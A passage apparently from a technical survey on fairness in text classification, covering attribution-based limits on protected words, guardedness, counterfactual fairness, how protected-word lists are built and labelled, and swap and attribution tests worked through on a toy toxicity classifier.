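A developer can limit how much protected words contribute to a score instead of comparing pairs of texts. This requires an attribution method, which gives each word a number for its contribution. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) explains that in a linear model, a feature's attribution is its value times its coefficient. In the toy classifier, "gay" contributes 3 to the logit of any comment that contains it.

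Liu and Avci add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. If $a_i$ is the attribution of word $i$ and $t_i$ is a target value, the penalty is

$$\sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2,$$

with a target of 0 for identity terms and no pressure on other words. A penalty of this kind pushes attributions towards zero without guaranteeing that they get there. For an explicit limit, one can use the score in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), which defines a classifier's reliance on sensitive words in a text as the largest absolute attribution among them, and require it to stay below some threshold.

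Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, measure how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. Their formula is

$$P = \mathbf{w}^{T} J \mathbf{v},$$

where $J$ holds the absolute derivative of each class's probability with respect to each input feature. The vector $\mathbf{w}$ weights the classes, and $\mathbf{v}$ weights the features, which for text are the numbers that represent each word. Both consist of non-negative weights that sum to one.

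The choice of $\mathbf{v}$ determines what the limit forbids. One option is to give weight only to words on a list of gendered terms, so the classifier can use "volleyball" freely. The other is to train a second model to predict gender from the text and weight each word by how strongly it affects that model's prediction. With these weights, a limit on $P$ covers proxies that nobody listed, including useful ones.

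Krishna and colleagues prove that $P$ is zero for any classifier with statistical parity when $\mathbf{v}$ covers only protected features, but in the proof they take parity to mean that the output stays the same when only the protected features change. This condition is unawareness rather than equal selection rates. Kusner and colleagues' insurer, who predicts accidents from car colour alone, would have a $P$ of zero and still predict a higher accident rate for one racial group.

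The derivative can also be small even when the classifier uses the word. In the toy classifier, the derivative of $p$ with respect to "gay" is $3p(1-p)$, which is 0.59 for "Some people are gay". If the comment also contained insults that raised the logit to 8, the derivative would fall to 0.001, although the weight of "gay" would stay the same. Liu and Avci avoid this by adding up derivatives along a path from a blank input to the actual text.

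If every listed word has zero attribution in a linear classifier, the classifier satisfies counterfactual token fairness, and merely mentioning a group with one of those words doesn't change its output. Unlisted words can still affect the output.

Some evidence suggests that attributions and group outcomes can change separately. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a legal language model on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and added a penalty meant to weaken stereotypes. Over five training runs, the penalty consistently made the explanations worse, because the model was less able to reproduce its prediction from the highest-ranked words alone. The gaps between demographic groups did not shrink. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. The study did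 not measure reliance on protected words, so it is only indirect evidence against attribution-based definitions, but El Kacemi and colleagues have good reason to advise measuring fairness directly.

### Hiding the attribute itself

The versions so far depend on a list of words or on a way of weighting them. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, address the attribute directly. They divide a classifier into an encoder $h$, which turns a text $x$ into an internal representation $h(x)$ (a list of numbers), and a final step $c$, which classifies the text from that representation. The attribute has "leaked" if another model can be trained to predict it from $h(x)$ better than chance, and is "guarded" otherwise. They describe their aim as "fairness by blindness".

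If the attribute $A$ is fully guarded, the representation $H$ is statistically independent of it. Anything computed from $H$ alone is then independent of $A$, so a classifier that uses only $H$ satisfies demographic parity, which unawareness does not require. An employer who hires on typing speed alone satisfies unawareness even if one group types faster on average. A classifier that used only a guarded representation of the applicants would have to select both groups at the same rate.

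He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a related conflict. They tested their methods on images, but the result applies to any numerical representation. Suppose that 20% of the comments from one group are toxic and 10% of those from another. Let a linear score average $m_1$ on toxic comments and $m_0$ on the rest, with no difference between the groups within either class. The groups' overall averages then differ by

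$$(0.20 - 0.10)(m_1 - m_0).$$

The difference disappears only if $m_1 = m_0$, in which case toxic and harmless comments get the same score on average. A developer who wants a useful linear score can equalise the groups' average scores either overall or among comments with the same true label, but not both.

Guarding the attribute also allows a classifier's decision to depend on which group a text mentions, which unawareness forbids. Suppose that half of the comments about gay people and half of those about straight people are about sport, and the rest are about films. An encoder gives the classifier a single number, which is 1 for comments that mention gay people and sport or straight people and films, and 0 otherwise. The classifier removes every comment with a 1. This removes half of the comments about each group, and nobody can infer the group from the number, so the attribute is guarded.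 Yet swapping "gay" and "straight" reverses every decision, because guarding makes the number independent of the group across the population of comments but doesn't guarantee that an individual text would be treated the same if it mentioned the other group.

A leak does not prove that the classifier uses the attribute, because the classifier's final step may ignore the part of the representation that reveals it.

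The restated standard depends on which models count as "another model". *LEACE* (2023) shows that no linear model can predict the attribute from a representation if and only if the representation has the same average for every group, and that this is equivalent to statistical parity for every linear classifier. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a binary classifier's predictions from such a representation reveal nothing about the attribute.

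Without further assumptions, equal average scores are weak protection because they do not guarantee equal decisions. If a representation is always 0 for one group and equally often −1 or 1 for the other, both averages are 0, but a cut-off of 0.5 selects half of the second group and none of the first. He and colleagues warn that linear guarding does not imply independence, and that more flexible models may still recover the attribute. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, therefore aim for full independence, which leaves no information about the attribute for any model to recover.

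### Imagining a different author

Kusner and colleagues' own standard, counterfactual fairness, has a formal version that could in principle apply to text. Let $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ be the prediction that a person would have received if their protected attribute had been $a'$. For someone whose attribute is actually $a$ and whose other features are $x$, the standard requires

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid x, a)$$

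for every output $y$ and every other possible value $a'$. The calculation has three steps. One first uses what is known about the person to estimate background factors that nobody observes, then changes $A$, and finally works out how the other features and the prediction would change as a result.

The last step needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature arises from its causes. For an insurer, this might be one equation for car colour and one for accidents. For a job application, the model would have to describe how the applicant's sex or race affects the choice of topic, the vocabulary, the grammar and the spelling, and how each word affects the next. Nobody can check such a model directly, because no applicant has written the same letter both as a member of one group and as a member of another. Garg and colleagues say that most machine learning problems do not fit causal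 graphs of this kind. They also cite the objection that race is socially constructed, so it may make no sense to change a person's race and hold everything else fixed.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that the protected attribute does not influence, directly or indirectly. This result is little help with text if the author's group influences everything the author writes. Cooper and Bousdira's logical version, which bars every feature downstream of a protected attribute in the causal graph, would then bar the whole text. Some researchers exempt influences they consider acceptable, such as influence through a qualification that one sex obtains more often, but Cooper and Bousdira leave that judgement to experts in each field.

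Counterfactual token fairness avoids most of these difficulties by changing an identity term in the text instead of a person's group. It implicitly assumes a very simple causal model in which that term can vary while every other word stays the same. This assumption is reasonable when a comment mentions a group, but much less plausible for the author's own group, which may affect every sentence.

### The toy classifier under each definition

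The table compares the original toy classifier with two altered versions, one that deletes "gay" and "straight" from every comment and one that replaces each with a mask token of weight 2. The list of identity terms contains only those two words, the tolerance is 0.05, and neither word is necessary for the task. For the last two definitions, the protected attribute is the author's sexual orientation.

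| Definition | Original | Words deleted | Words masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected words not used unless necessary | Fails | Passes, unless "drag" counts as protected | Arguable |
| Output depends only on masked text | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Counterfactual token fairness | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| No attribution to identity terms | Fails | Passes | Fails, if the token counts as one |
| Attribute not recoverable | Fails | Fails | Fails |
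| Counterfactual fairness | Depends on the causal model | Depends on the causal model | Depends on the causal model |

Whether the masked version meets the word-level definition is debatable, because the token stands for protected words and still raises the score. But Greco and colleagues list replacing such words with a broader term among their remedies.

All three versions fail on recoverability if gay authors use "drag" more often than other authors. Suppose the word appears in 10% of gay authors' comments and 1% of other authors'. In a sample with equal numbers from each group, 91% of the comments containing it would come from gay authors. If a moderator deletes the two identity terms and removes every comment that scores above 0.3, gay authors lose 10% of their comments and other authors lose 1%. Counterfactual fairness also fails if a person's orientation influences whether they write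 about drag.

Deleting "drag" too would give every comment a score of 0.12, so the classifier would pass all six definitions but be useless. In a real classifier that uses thousands of other words, deleting "drag" would do much less harm, but it would also affect sentences like "Drag the file into the folder", which the toy classifier scores at 0.38.

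## Choosing which words count as protected

Anyone who wants to mask protected words or limit their influence first has to choose which characteristics to protect and then decide, word by word, what falls under them. Depending on these choices, the same classifier can look almost compliant or far from compliant.

### Which categories

Greco and colleagues take their categories from the UK Equality Act 2010. Its nine protected characteristics are race, sex, sexual orientation, age, disability, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. Race includes nationality, so "Polish" falls under it, and religion or belief includes having no religion, so "atheist" does too. The Act does not list socio-economic status, genetic heritage or physical appearance, although Greco and colleagues note efforts to add them.

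Other researchers categorize protected words differently. *TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) uses three broad groups and leaves out age and disability. It merges race, nationality and ethnicity because the boundaries between these concepts vary across cultures. Lohia separates nationality from race and counts "muslims" as a religious term, whereas El Kacemi and colleagues put "muslim", "christian" and "orthodox" on their list of ethnic terms. These differences matter little to a developer who masks every category, but they affect any result reported for just one.

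A statute's list of protected categories is a defensible starting point for an organisation that has to obey the statute, but the list doesn't specify which words belong to each category.

### Fixed lists

The simplest method is to write a list. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) chose 51 common identity terms by hand and counted them in comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and "queer" appeared in 0.30% of toxic comments and 0.06% of all comments. "Atheist" was about equally common in the two groups. They called their focus on a small set of terms "only a first step", but later researchers reused lists of about this size.

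Klu and Sethi built a much larger list of 15,123 English terms. They started from sources such as United Nations population tables and glossaries of LGBTQ terms. Language experts then added grammatical variants, common misspellings and combinations such as "trans folks". Each entry records whether the term is neutral or pejorative and whether it has a meaning unrelated to identity. Meta instead built its list from terms that people use for themselves, not just dictionary terms.

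A longer list is not necessarily better. For religion, Lohia took the 100 most frequent words in five religious and philosophical books and kept 54 after filtering, including "holy" and "rome". His disability list includes "police", "alcohol", "help" and "loser". Masking "loser" in a toxicity classifier would hide an ordinary insult without protecting people with disabilities.

Single words are also a poor fit for some categories. *Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, a 2019 paper, collects phrases such as "a person with dyslexia" and the discouraged phrase "a slow learner". A list of single words either misses "slow learner" or includes "slow", which also appears in unrelated phrases such as "slow train".

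### Five ways of labelling the same 400 words

Greco and colleagues compared lists, people and a language model as ways of identifying protected words. They used each to label the same 400 words, which an attribution method had ranked as the most influential on a toxicity classifier.

The two experts, both members of the research team, read the Equality Act, agreed on the task and then labelled the words independently. The crowdworkers chose one of the nine categories or "none of the above" for each word. The researchers excluded anyone who failed simple checks, such as recognising that "friendly" is not toxic, which left 246 people and about five answers per word. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the early ChatGPT period, definitions of the categories and asked it for a category, a confidence score and an explanation. The fifth source of labels was a list of 51 terms from earlier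 work, including work by Dixon and colleagues.

To compare the labels, Greco and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned the same number of "protected" labels as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

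Correcting for chance matters because most of the 400 words are plainly unprotected. The first expert labelled 18% of them protected and the second 16.5%, so they would agree by chance on $0.18 \times 0.165 + 0.82 \times 0.835 \approx 71\%$ of the words. Their kappa of 0.81 means they agreed on about 94.5% of the words, or 378.

| Labeller | Words labelled protected | Kappa with first expert | Kappa with second expert |
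|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 72 (18%) | – | 0.81 |
| Second expert | 66 (17%) | 0.81 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 93 (23%) | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Crowdworkers | 108 (27%) | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 51-term list | 9 (2%) | At most 0.19 | At most 0.21 |

The limits in the last row follow from the counts, on the generous assumption that both experts accepted all nine words. The list would then agree with the first expert on 84% of words, slightly more than the crowdworkers' 81.5%, but only because it labels almost every word unprotected. Kappa corrects for the agreement this would produce by chance.

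The counts and kappas together imply that GPT-3.5 found 61 of the first expert's 72 words and added 32 of its own, while the crowdworkers found 53 and added 55. If one treats the expert as correct, GPT-3.5 missed fewer words than the crowdworkers and wrongly flagged fewer.

The expert standard is itself doubtful, because it is the reading of two colleagues, who disagreed on about 22 words. The comparison also somewhat favours the model, which received definitions of the categories, while the crowdworkers' question gave only their names. The rule for combining the crowd's answers also made it easy for a word to count as protected. Votes for all nine categories together only had to outnumber "none of the above", so three people who chose age, race and religion could outvote two who chose none.

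The measured degree of unawareness therefore depends on who labels the words. For the same classifier, the protected share of the most influential words is 2% when they are labelled using the short list and 27% when they are labelled by the crowd. An organisation could report near-compliance by choosing the short list. Using one labeller throughout can hide the protected words it fails to recognise. Greco and colleagues used GPT-3.5 both to choose the words for removal and to count those that remained influential after retraining, so any protected word GPT-3.5 missed would be neither removed nor counted.

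### Newer models as labellers

GPT-3.5 is far behind the models of late 2026, and results on related tasks suggest that a current model would label words better. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), 73 people and more than 40 language-model set-ups decided whether "they" was singular or plural in 174 passages from Reddit. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators. Only one person beat the model, with 95.7%. But people's explanations of the difficult cases revealed inconsistencies in the labelling scheme, which a score against that scheme cannot show.

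Deciding whether a word is protected takes more judgement than deciding whether "they" is plural, so ratings of how private a text is may be a closer comparison. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model trained on a larger one's ratings agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other (0.51 and 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect). It agreed better with the average rating (0.74). So a model can approximate a consensus without settling the cases where people disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) reports that language models rated texts as slightly more private than people did (2.6 on average against 2.4). GPT-3.5 erred in the same direction when it labelled more words as protected than either expert did.

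### Words whose status depends on their use

GPT-3.5 labelled "headscarf" as religion and belief, with a confidence of 90 out of 100. Greco and colleagues count this as a strength because a classifier could use the word as a proxy. But a headscarf is a piece of clothing, and the crowdworkers had to judge whether a word was "referring to" a category. If associated words count too, the standard no longer covers only explicit use and has no obvious limit. A model may also associate words with groups because of stereotypes in its training data.

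Words with several senses, such as "black", cause a different problem. Greco and colleagues give each word one label for all sentences, and any single label for such a word will be wrong for some uses. In a preliminary test, they had the language model label the words again with up to ten example sentences each. The new labels overlapped with the old ones by 75%, with some contradictions, especially when the sentences were long. The test shows that context changes the labels, but it doesn't show which set was more accurate.

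Klu and Sethi tried to judge each use of a term separately. Their tool analyses the grammar of a sentence, keeps a term if it describes a person and drops it if it describes a thing. When tested against people's labels on online comments, the tool's filters missed more real references to groups than matching words against the list did, and they performed worse overall. Taken literally, this rule would drop "homosexual" from "the homosexual marriage bill", because the word describes a marriage.

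They also tested word matching as an aid to human labellers. At least five people marked the identity terms in each of 337 comments. On a scale that corrects for chance, their agreement was about 0.40 without help, 0.76 when the tool suggested every listed term and 0.63 when it first filtered out terms used in other senses. Agreement may have risen only because people accepted the same suggestions.

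Another option is to have people label whole comments instead of using a word list. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced a large set of online comments that crowdworkers had labelled for references to identity. Such labels take account of context, but a developer can't tell from them which words to mask.

Word lists go out of date as slang changes, so Greco and colleagues recommend asking a language model to update the list periodically. They also released a dictionary of 540 protected words drawn from 15,000 candidates. Slurs need a further decision because they name a group and are also evidence of abuse. A toxicity filter may therefore be allowed to use them under the exception for protected words that the task requires. Reclaimed slurs such as "queer" also depend on context. Klu and Sethi mark terms that can demean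 a group as "pejorative", but this mark cannot show whether a particular use is abusive.

An English list also can't simply be translated. Spanish distinguishes a male lawyer, "abogado", from a female one, "abogada", so a Spanish list of gendered words would have to include most occupations. Bengali pronouns, by contrast, do not distinguish "he" from "she". Klu and Sethi designed their format for several languages but describe only the English list. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tests 17 language models on hate speech about identity in Bengali. The study also had 55 annotators from varied cultural backgrounds label 100 examples, to estimate how much agreement to expect from people on this task.

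### Keywords and entity recognition in court judgments

Word lists can also determine which documents count as being about a protected group. El Kacemi and colleagues searched 1,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights for 23 words, such as "Roma", "Kurdish", "refugee" or "minority", and placed the 136 judgments containing any of them in the protected ethnic group. An entity recogniser, a program that finds names of people, places and groups in text, placed only 59 there, because it had to recognise the word as a name in its sentence.

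Greco and colleagues left out nationalities such as "British" because almost every judgment names the country defending the case. Including them would have put about half of the judgments in the protected group. Yet nationality is part of race under the Equality Act definition they used.

The gender list worked less well. It contains 40 words, including "he", "his" and "her", and 931 of the 1,000 judgments matched at least one. The list mixes words for men and women, so it separates judgments that contain a gendered word from those that don't, and can't be used to compare how women and men fare.

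The study concluded that a penalty on stereotypes failed to narrow the gaps between ethnic groups, whether it used keywords or the recogniser. Of the seven legal articles with enough cases, an average of 5.8 showed no detectable change with keywords and 5.0 with the recogniser. This agreement is limited reassurance, because a penalty with no effect on the gaps will look ineffective however one defines the groups.

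### Asking people which texts to treat alike

In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) altered online comments to mention a different group, then asked crowdworkers whether a moderation system should treat the two versions of each comment alike. Asking about pairs of texts instead of single words shows the word in context and ties the answer to a task. The task matters because, as Dorner and colleagues point out, two biographies that differ only in gender may deserve the same treatment from an employer but not from a dating site.

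Their first study used 720 pairs of texts that swapped male and female, Christian and Muslim, or black and white. They made the pairs by replacing listed words, by using a model trained to rewrite mentions of groups, or by asking GPT-3 for a rewrite. Nine people judged each pair. Depending on the method, the majority thought treating the two texts differently would be unfair for 94% to 97.5% of pairs. People gave that answer in 83% to 86% of individual judgments.

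Agreement was lower for a random sample of 500 pairs from a larger pool, which also included swaps between different kinds of group. For 78.8% of these pairs, most annotators wanted equal treatment. One comment began "You boys don't go fishing", and the altered version replaced "boys" with "Hindus". Annotators often rejected equal treatment for such pairs because naming the group could sound mocking. These are asymmetric counterfactuals, meaning pairs that differ only in an identity term but deserve different outputs. A word list can't identify them, because "Hindus" is a protected word whether or not the pair deserves equal treatment.

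People cannot judge every pair, so Dorner and colleagues trained a model on 5,490 judged pairs to predict the rest. Even at its most sensitive setting, the model identified only 47% of the pairs that people thought deserved different treatment, and it wrongly rejected 13% of the others. Noise in the human answers was part of the difficulty. When the researchers collected two more opinions on 500 doubtful pairs that one person had said deserved equal treatment, the majority disagreed with that person in 47% of cases.

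The participants all lived in the United States, and Dorner and colleagues warn that the participants were neither experts in discrimination law nor the people most affected by moderation. A majority vote can also override a minority that sees a real wrong, so the researchers suggest some applications might require equal treatment whenever one participant asks for it. For high-stakes uses, they recommend collecting new judgements from experts and affected people for each task, and repeating this as language and social conditions change.

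## Measuring whether a classifier relies on protected words

Once an auditor has a list of protected words, they can use swapping or attribution tests to check whether the classifier relies on them. Swapping tests replace the words and measure how the score changes. Attribution tests leave the text unchanged and estimate how much each word contributed to the score. The results can differ. For example, if names from two groups affect the score equally, an attribution test can detect that effect, but swapping one group's name for the other's will not.

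### Swapping words and averaging the change

A swapping test needs texts that name one group and could name another instead. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* applied such a test to hate speech detectors, using online comments about black or white people, women or men, and Christians, Muslims or Jews. The researchers left out comments that named more than one group of the same type, as well as comments with insulting references to a group, because a slur can be fair evidence of toxicity. They took equal numbers of comments about each group, replaced the words for that group with those for every other group in turn, and scored all the versions.

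Suppose comment $x$ names group $g$, and let $x^{(g')}$ be the version rewritten to name group $g'$. Let $f$ be the probability of whichever label the classifier chose for the original comment. With $k$ groups, the gap for that comment is

$$U(x) = \left| f(x) - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{g' \neq g} f\!\left(x^{(g')}\right) \right|.$$

The average of $U$ over all comments is the classifier's swap gap. For BERT, a 2018 language model that the researchers trained on such comments, the gap was 3.2 percentage points for race, 1.3 for religion and 0.7 for gender. For Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model that they simply asked for a judgement, it was 2.6 points for race, 3.3 for religion and 2.4 for gender.

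With three groups, differences in opposite directions can cancel out in $U$. If a comment about Christians scores 0.5, its Muslim version 0.7 and its Jewish version 0.3, the two rewritten versions average 0.5 and $U$ is zero, even though each swap changed the score by 0.2. An auditor can avoid this by taking the absolute difference for each swap before averaging. Absolute differences hide which group the classifier treats worse, so the auditor should also report the signed average.

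The swap gap also depends on which comments are in the test set. The toy classifier adds 3 to the logit for "gay", so swapping "gay" for "straight" lowers the score of "Some people are gay" by 0.61. In a comment with enough insults to raise the logit to 8, the same swap lowers the score by only 0.006. A test set with equal numbers of both kinds of comment would have a swap gap of 0.31, and adding more insulting comments would shrink the gap without any change to the classifier. Comparing logits avoids this problem because the logit falls by 3 in both cases.

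A small swap gap also doesn't guarantee similar error rates across groups. When the researchers trained BERT on comments together with their swapped versions, its swap gap for race fell from 3.2 to 0.5 points. But the difference in how often it missed toxic comments about black and white people grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

### Scoring the contribution of each word

Occlusion, the simplest attribution method, scores each word by how much the classifier's output changes when that word is removed. Removing "gay" from "Some people are gay" lowers the toy classifier's score from 0.73 to 0.12, so "gay" gets 0.61. But occlusion can miss a word's influence when another word in the text has the same effect. If a classifier flags any comment containing "gay" or "lesbian", deleting either word alone from "gay and lesbian couples" changes nothing, so both get zero.

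Integrated Gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), changes all the words together. It starts from a baseline $x'$ that carries no information, which for text can be a row of zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) gives the formula for input number $i$ as

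$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The derivative is the rate at which the score changes as $x_i$ changes. The integral averages that rate along the path, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the distance travelled. In practice, a program approximates the integral by adding up the derivatives at 20 to 300 points, which is enough to come within 5% of the exact value. The results for all inputs sum to the difference between the score at $x$ and the score at the baseline.

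In the toy classifier, each word's input is 0 or 1. "My gay friend performs in drag" scores 0.924, and the baseline, with neither "gay" nor "drag", scores 0.119. Integrated Gradients divides the difference of 0.805 between the two words. The weight for "gay" is twice the weight for "drag", so its derivative is also twice as large everywhere on the path. "Gay" therefore receives 0.537 and "drag" receives 0.268.

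A real language model represents each word by hundreds of numbers, each with its own attribution. The auditor has to combine these attributions, either by averaging them or by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The second option keeps the size of the word's contribution but loses whether it was positive or negative.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among cooperating players. The players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction (*Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, 2019). Each feature's share is its average contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

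The comparison again uses the score with neither word as the reference point. Adding "gay" first raises the toy score from 0.119 to 0.731, a contribution of 0.612. Adding it after "drag" raises the score from 0.378 to 0.924, a contribution of 0.547. The average is 0.579, which leaves 0.226 for "drag". Both methods divide the same 0.805 without error but assign different amounts to "gay", so a word's score depends partly on the method, even for a classifier with two known weights.

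SHAP needs much more computation as texts get longer, because 20 words have about a million possible subsets. Computing the values exactly is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that stays fast for large inputs. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), Lundberg and Lee's approximations assume that features are independent. This assumption fits words in a sentence poorly.

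Prediction sensitivity takes less compute because it uses derivatives only at the actual text. To compare it with people's opinions, Krishna and colleagues asked annotators whether a classifier's outputs seemed biased. For example, people might object if a classifier labelled the person in "she worked in a hospital" a nurse instead of a doctor. Prediction sensitivity correlated more strongly with the annotators' answers than a measure based on swapped texts did. This shows that it matches people's impressions of bias, but the annotators could not see what the classifier had used.

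### From single texts to the whole classifier

Word scores apply to one text at a time. To rank words for a classifier as a whole, Greco and colleagues add up a word's scores over all its occurrences and divide by the number of occurrences. If word $w$ occurs $n_w$ times with scores $a_1, \dots, a_{n_w}$, its overall score is

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{j=1}^{n_w} a_j.$$

They tried this on a BERT-based toxicity classifier that had flagged 36,148 of 153,164 Wikipedia comments as toxic. They ranked the words in the flagged comments with both Integrated Gradients and SHAP, then removed the top 50 words from the test comments, the top 100, and so on up to 700. After each removal, they measured the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that it flags. F1 fell sharply as roughly the first 250 words were removed. Removing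 words in the Integrated Gradients order lowered F1 faster at first, but the two rankings had about the same effect by 400 words.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP shared 307 of their top 400 words, or 77%. Integrated Gradients took about 0.2 seconds per text and SHAP about 30 seconds on the same graphics processor. At those speeds, explaining all the flagged comments would take two hours with Integrated Gradients and twelve and a half days with SHAP. Greco and colleagues chose Integrated Gradients for the rest of their work.

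The difference in speed depends on the model and settings. On Qwen3-4B, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* measured 1.8 seconds per text for Integrated Gradients and 1.4 for KernelSHAP, a common approximation of SHAP. Integrated Gradients also needed about five times as much memory.

### The share of influential words that are protected

Greco and colleagues measure reliance as the share of the top 400 words that GPT-3.5 labels as protected. On Wikipedia comments, the share was 23% (93 words). The same classifier flagged 7,224 of 439,163 reviews of American companies, and the share there was 19% (76 words). Only the texts had changed, so the share depends on the texts as well as the classifier, and a figure from one website may not hold on another.

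The share of protected words was lower in other tasks. For a classifier of political tweets and Reddit comments, 8% of the 200 most negative words and 6% of the 200 most positive words were protected. Among classifiers that recognise occupations from biographies, the share ranged from 5% for attorneys to 11% for nurses.

Dividing by frequency makes these shares hard to interpret. Suppose one word occurs 1,000 times with an average score of 0.02, and another occurs 3 times with an average score of 0.5. The second ranks higher, but its scores total 1.5, compared with 20 for the first. If the cut-off admits only one word, measured reliance is 0% when only the common word is protected, although that word accounts for 93% of the two words' combined effect, and 100% when only the rare word is protected, although that word accounts for 7%. The rare word's average also comes from only three texts.

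Only 11 of the nurse classifier's top 400 words, about 3%, concerned gender, but they included "she" and "her", which can appear in almost every biography of a woman. A better measure of overall influence would divide the total size of the protected words' scores by the total for all words. The average is still useful for finding rare words that have a large effect when they appear, so an auditor could report both.

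The ranking also covers only words that push flagged comments towards "toxic". If the toy classifier subtracted 3 for "straight", comments about straight people would be more likely to stay up, yet "straight" would never appear on the list. A word's scores can also cancel out in the average if they are positive in some texts and negative in others.

The cut-off of 400 words is also arbitrary. Greco and colleagues chose it because removing further words reduced F1 by less, which is a reason to stop near 400 but not at exactly 400. If all 93 protected words ranked in the top 200 and no others appeared in the top 800, reliance would be 47% with a cut-off of 200 and 12% with a cut-off of 800. Comparisons between classifiers make sense only at the same cut-off, and even then a protected word ranked first counts the same as one ranked 400th.

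Greco and colleagues do not set a level at which a classifier passes. They call 19% a significant reliance and 6% to 8% a moderate one. Read strictly, their definition would require zero after exempting the protected words that the task needs, but their count includes those words too.

After retraining a classifier, Greco and colleagues reuse both the labeller and the attribution method, Integrated Gradients, so they can fail both to remove and to detect a word that this method underrates. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* found a related problem in classifiers trained to have low attributions for protected words. When that training used gradients, Integrated Gradients became worse at identifying biased predictions, but occlusion remained effective. The problem may be smaller for Greco and colleagues because they change the training texts instead of penalising attributions. Still, a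 swapping test or a different attribution method would give more independent evidence.

### Objections to relying on explanations

Balkır and colleagues reviewed research that used explanations to study bias in language technology. They found few studies, nearly all on hate speech, and most applied an attribution method to only a few examples as an illustration.

They attribute part of the problem to most explanations being local, meaning that each applies to one text. An auditor has to choose which texts to examine, and so must already suspect a particular bias. An auditor who finds a problem in one text still doesn't know how many others share it. Averaging over thousands of texts, as Greco and colleagues later did, partly answers this objection. But the average doesn't show in which contexts a word matters, which a developer needs to know to fix the problem.

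People may also fail to recognise a bias even when an explanation shows it. If a hate speech detector wrongly flags African American English mainly because of reclaimed slurs, an auditor unfamiliar with that usage will see a high score on an apparent slur and conclude that the detector is working. Explanations can also misrepresent how much a model relies on protected attributes.

Balkır and colleagues' most basic objection is that auditors usually check only whether a model uses words explicitly associated with a protected group, such as gendered pronouns. The ideal behind this check is a "colourblind" model that receives the protected attribute and ignores it. This applies fairness through unawareness to the model instead of the data, and they suspect that it has the same weakness, since the model can still use proxies. Attribution methods could in principle detect proxies because they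 score every word, but an auditor who looks only at the scores of listed words will miss them.

### Whether word scores reveal or reduce bias

Attributions clearly reveal reliance on protected words in an extreme case. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, trained classifiers on biographies in which every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. An ordinary classifier's F1 score, out of 100, was 0 for male nurses and 15 for female surgeons. The attributions showed why, as "she" and "her" counted towards "nurse" and "he" counted against it.

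On less distorted data, better explanations and fairer results did not occur together. Brandl and colleagues tested methods designed to improve either explanations or fairness on real biographies and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. On the biographies, one fairness method halved the F1 gap between men and women from 2.0 to 1.0 points, but the overlap between the classifier's most important words and those marked by people fell slightly, from 52% to 49%. On the judgments, a method designed to produce better explanations raised this overlap from 49% to 57%, but the gap between cases against Eastern European and other states grew from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

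They also replaced gendered pronouns, titles and names in the biographies with neutral ones. The resulting classifier would do better on a check for protected words, but its F1 gap between men and women was 4.2 points, about twice the ordinary classifier's. In El Kacemi and colleagues' study, the stereotype penalty that worsened explanations barely changed the average gap in predictions between ethnic groups, which went from 11.9 to 11.7 points.

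These studies compare whole classifiers, so they don't show whether attributions can identify biased predictions within one classifier. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* tested this with 16 variants of attribution methods. For each variant, it measured the correlation across comments between the largest attribution on any protected word and the swap gap $U(x)$. A correlation of 1 would mean that the attributions tracked the gaps perfectly, and 0 that they were no help.

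The table gives results for race. "Size" means the square root of the sum of squares, attention is the weight a model gives each word when combining information, and the plain gradient is the derivative at the actual text. The second column shows the average drop in BERT's score for its chosen label when the researchers masked the words each method ranked highest.

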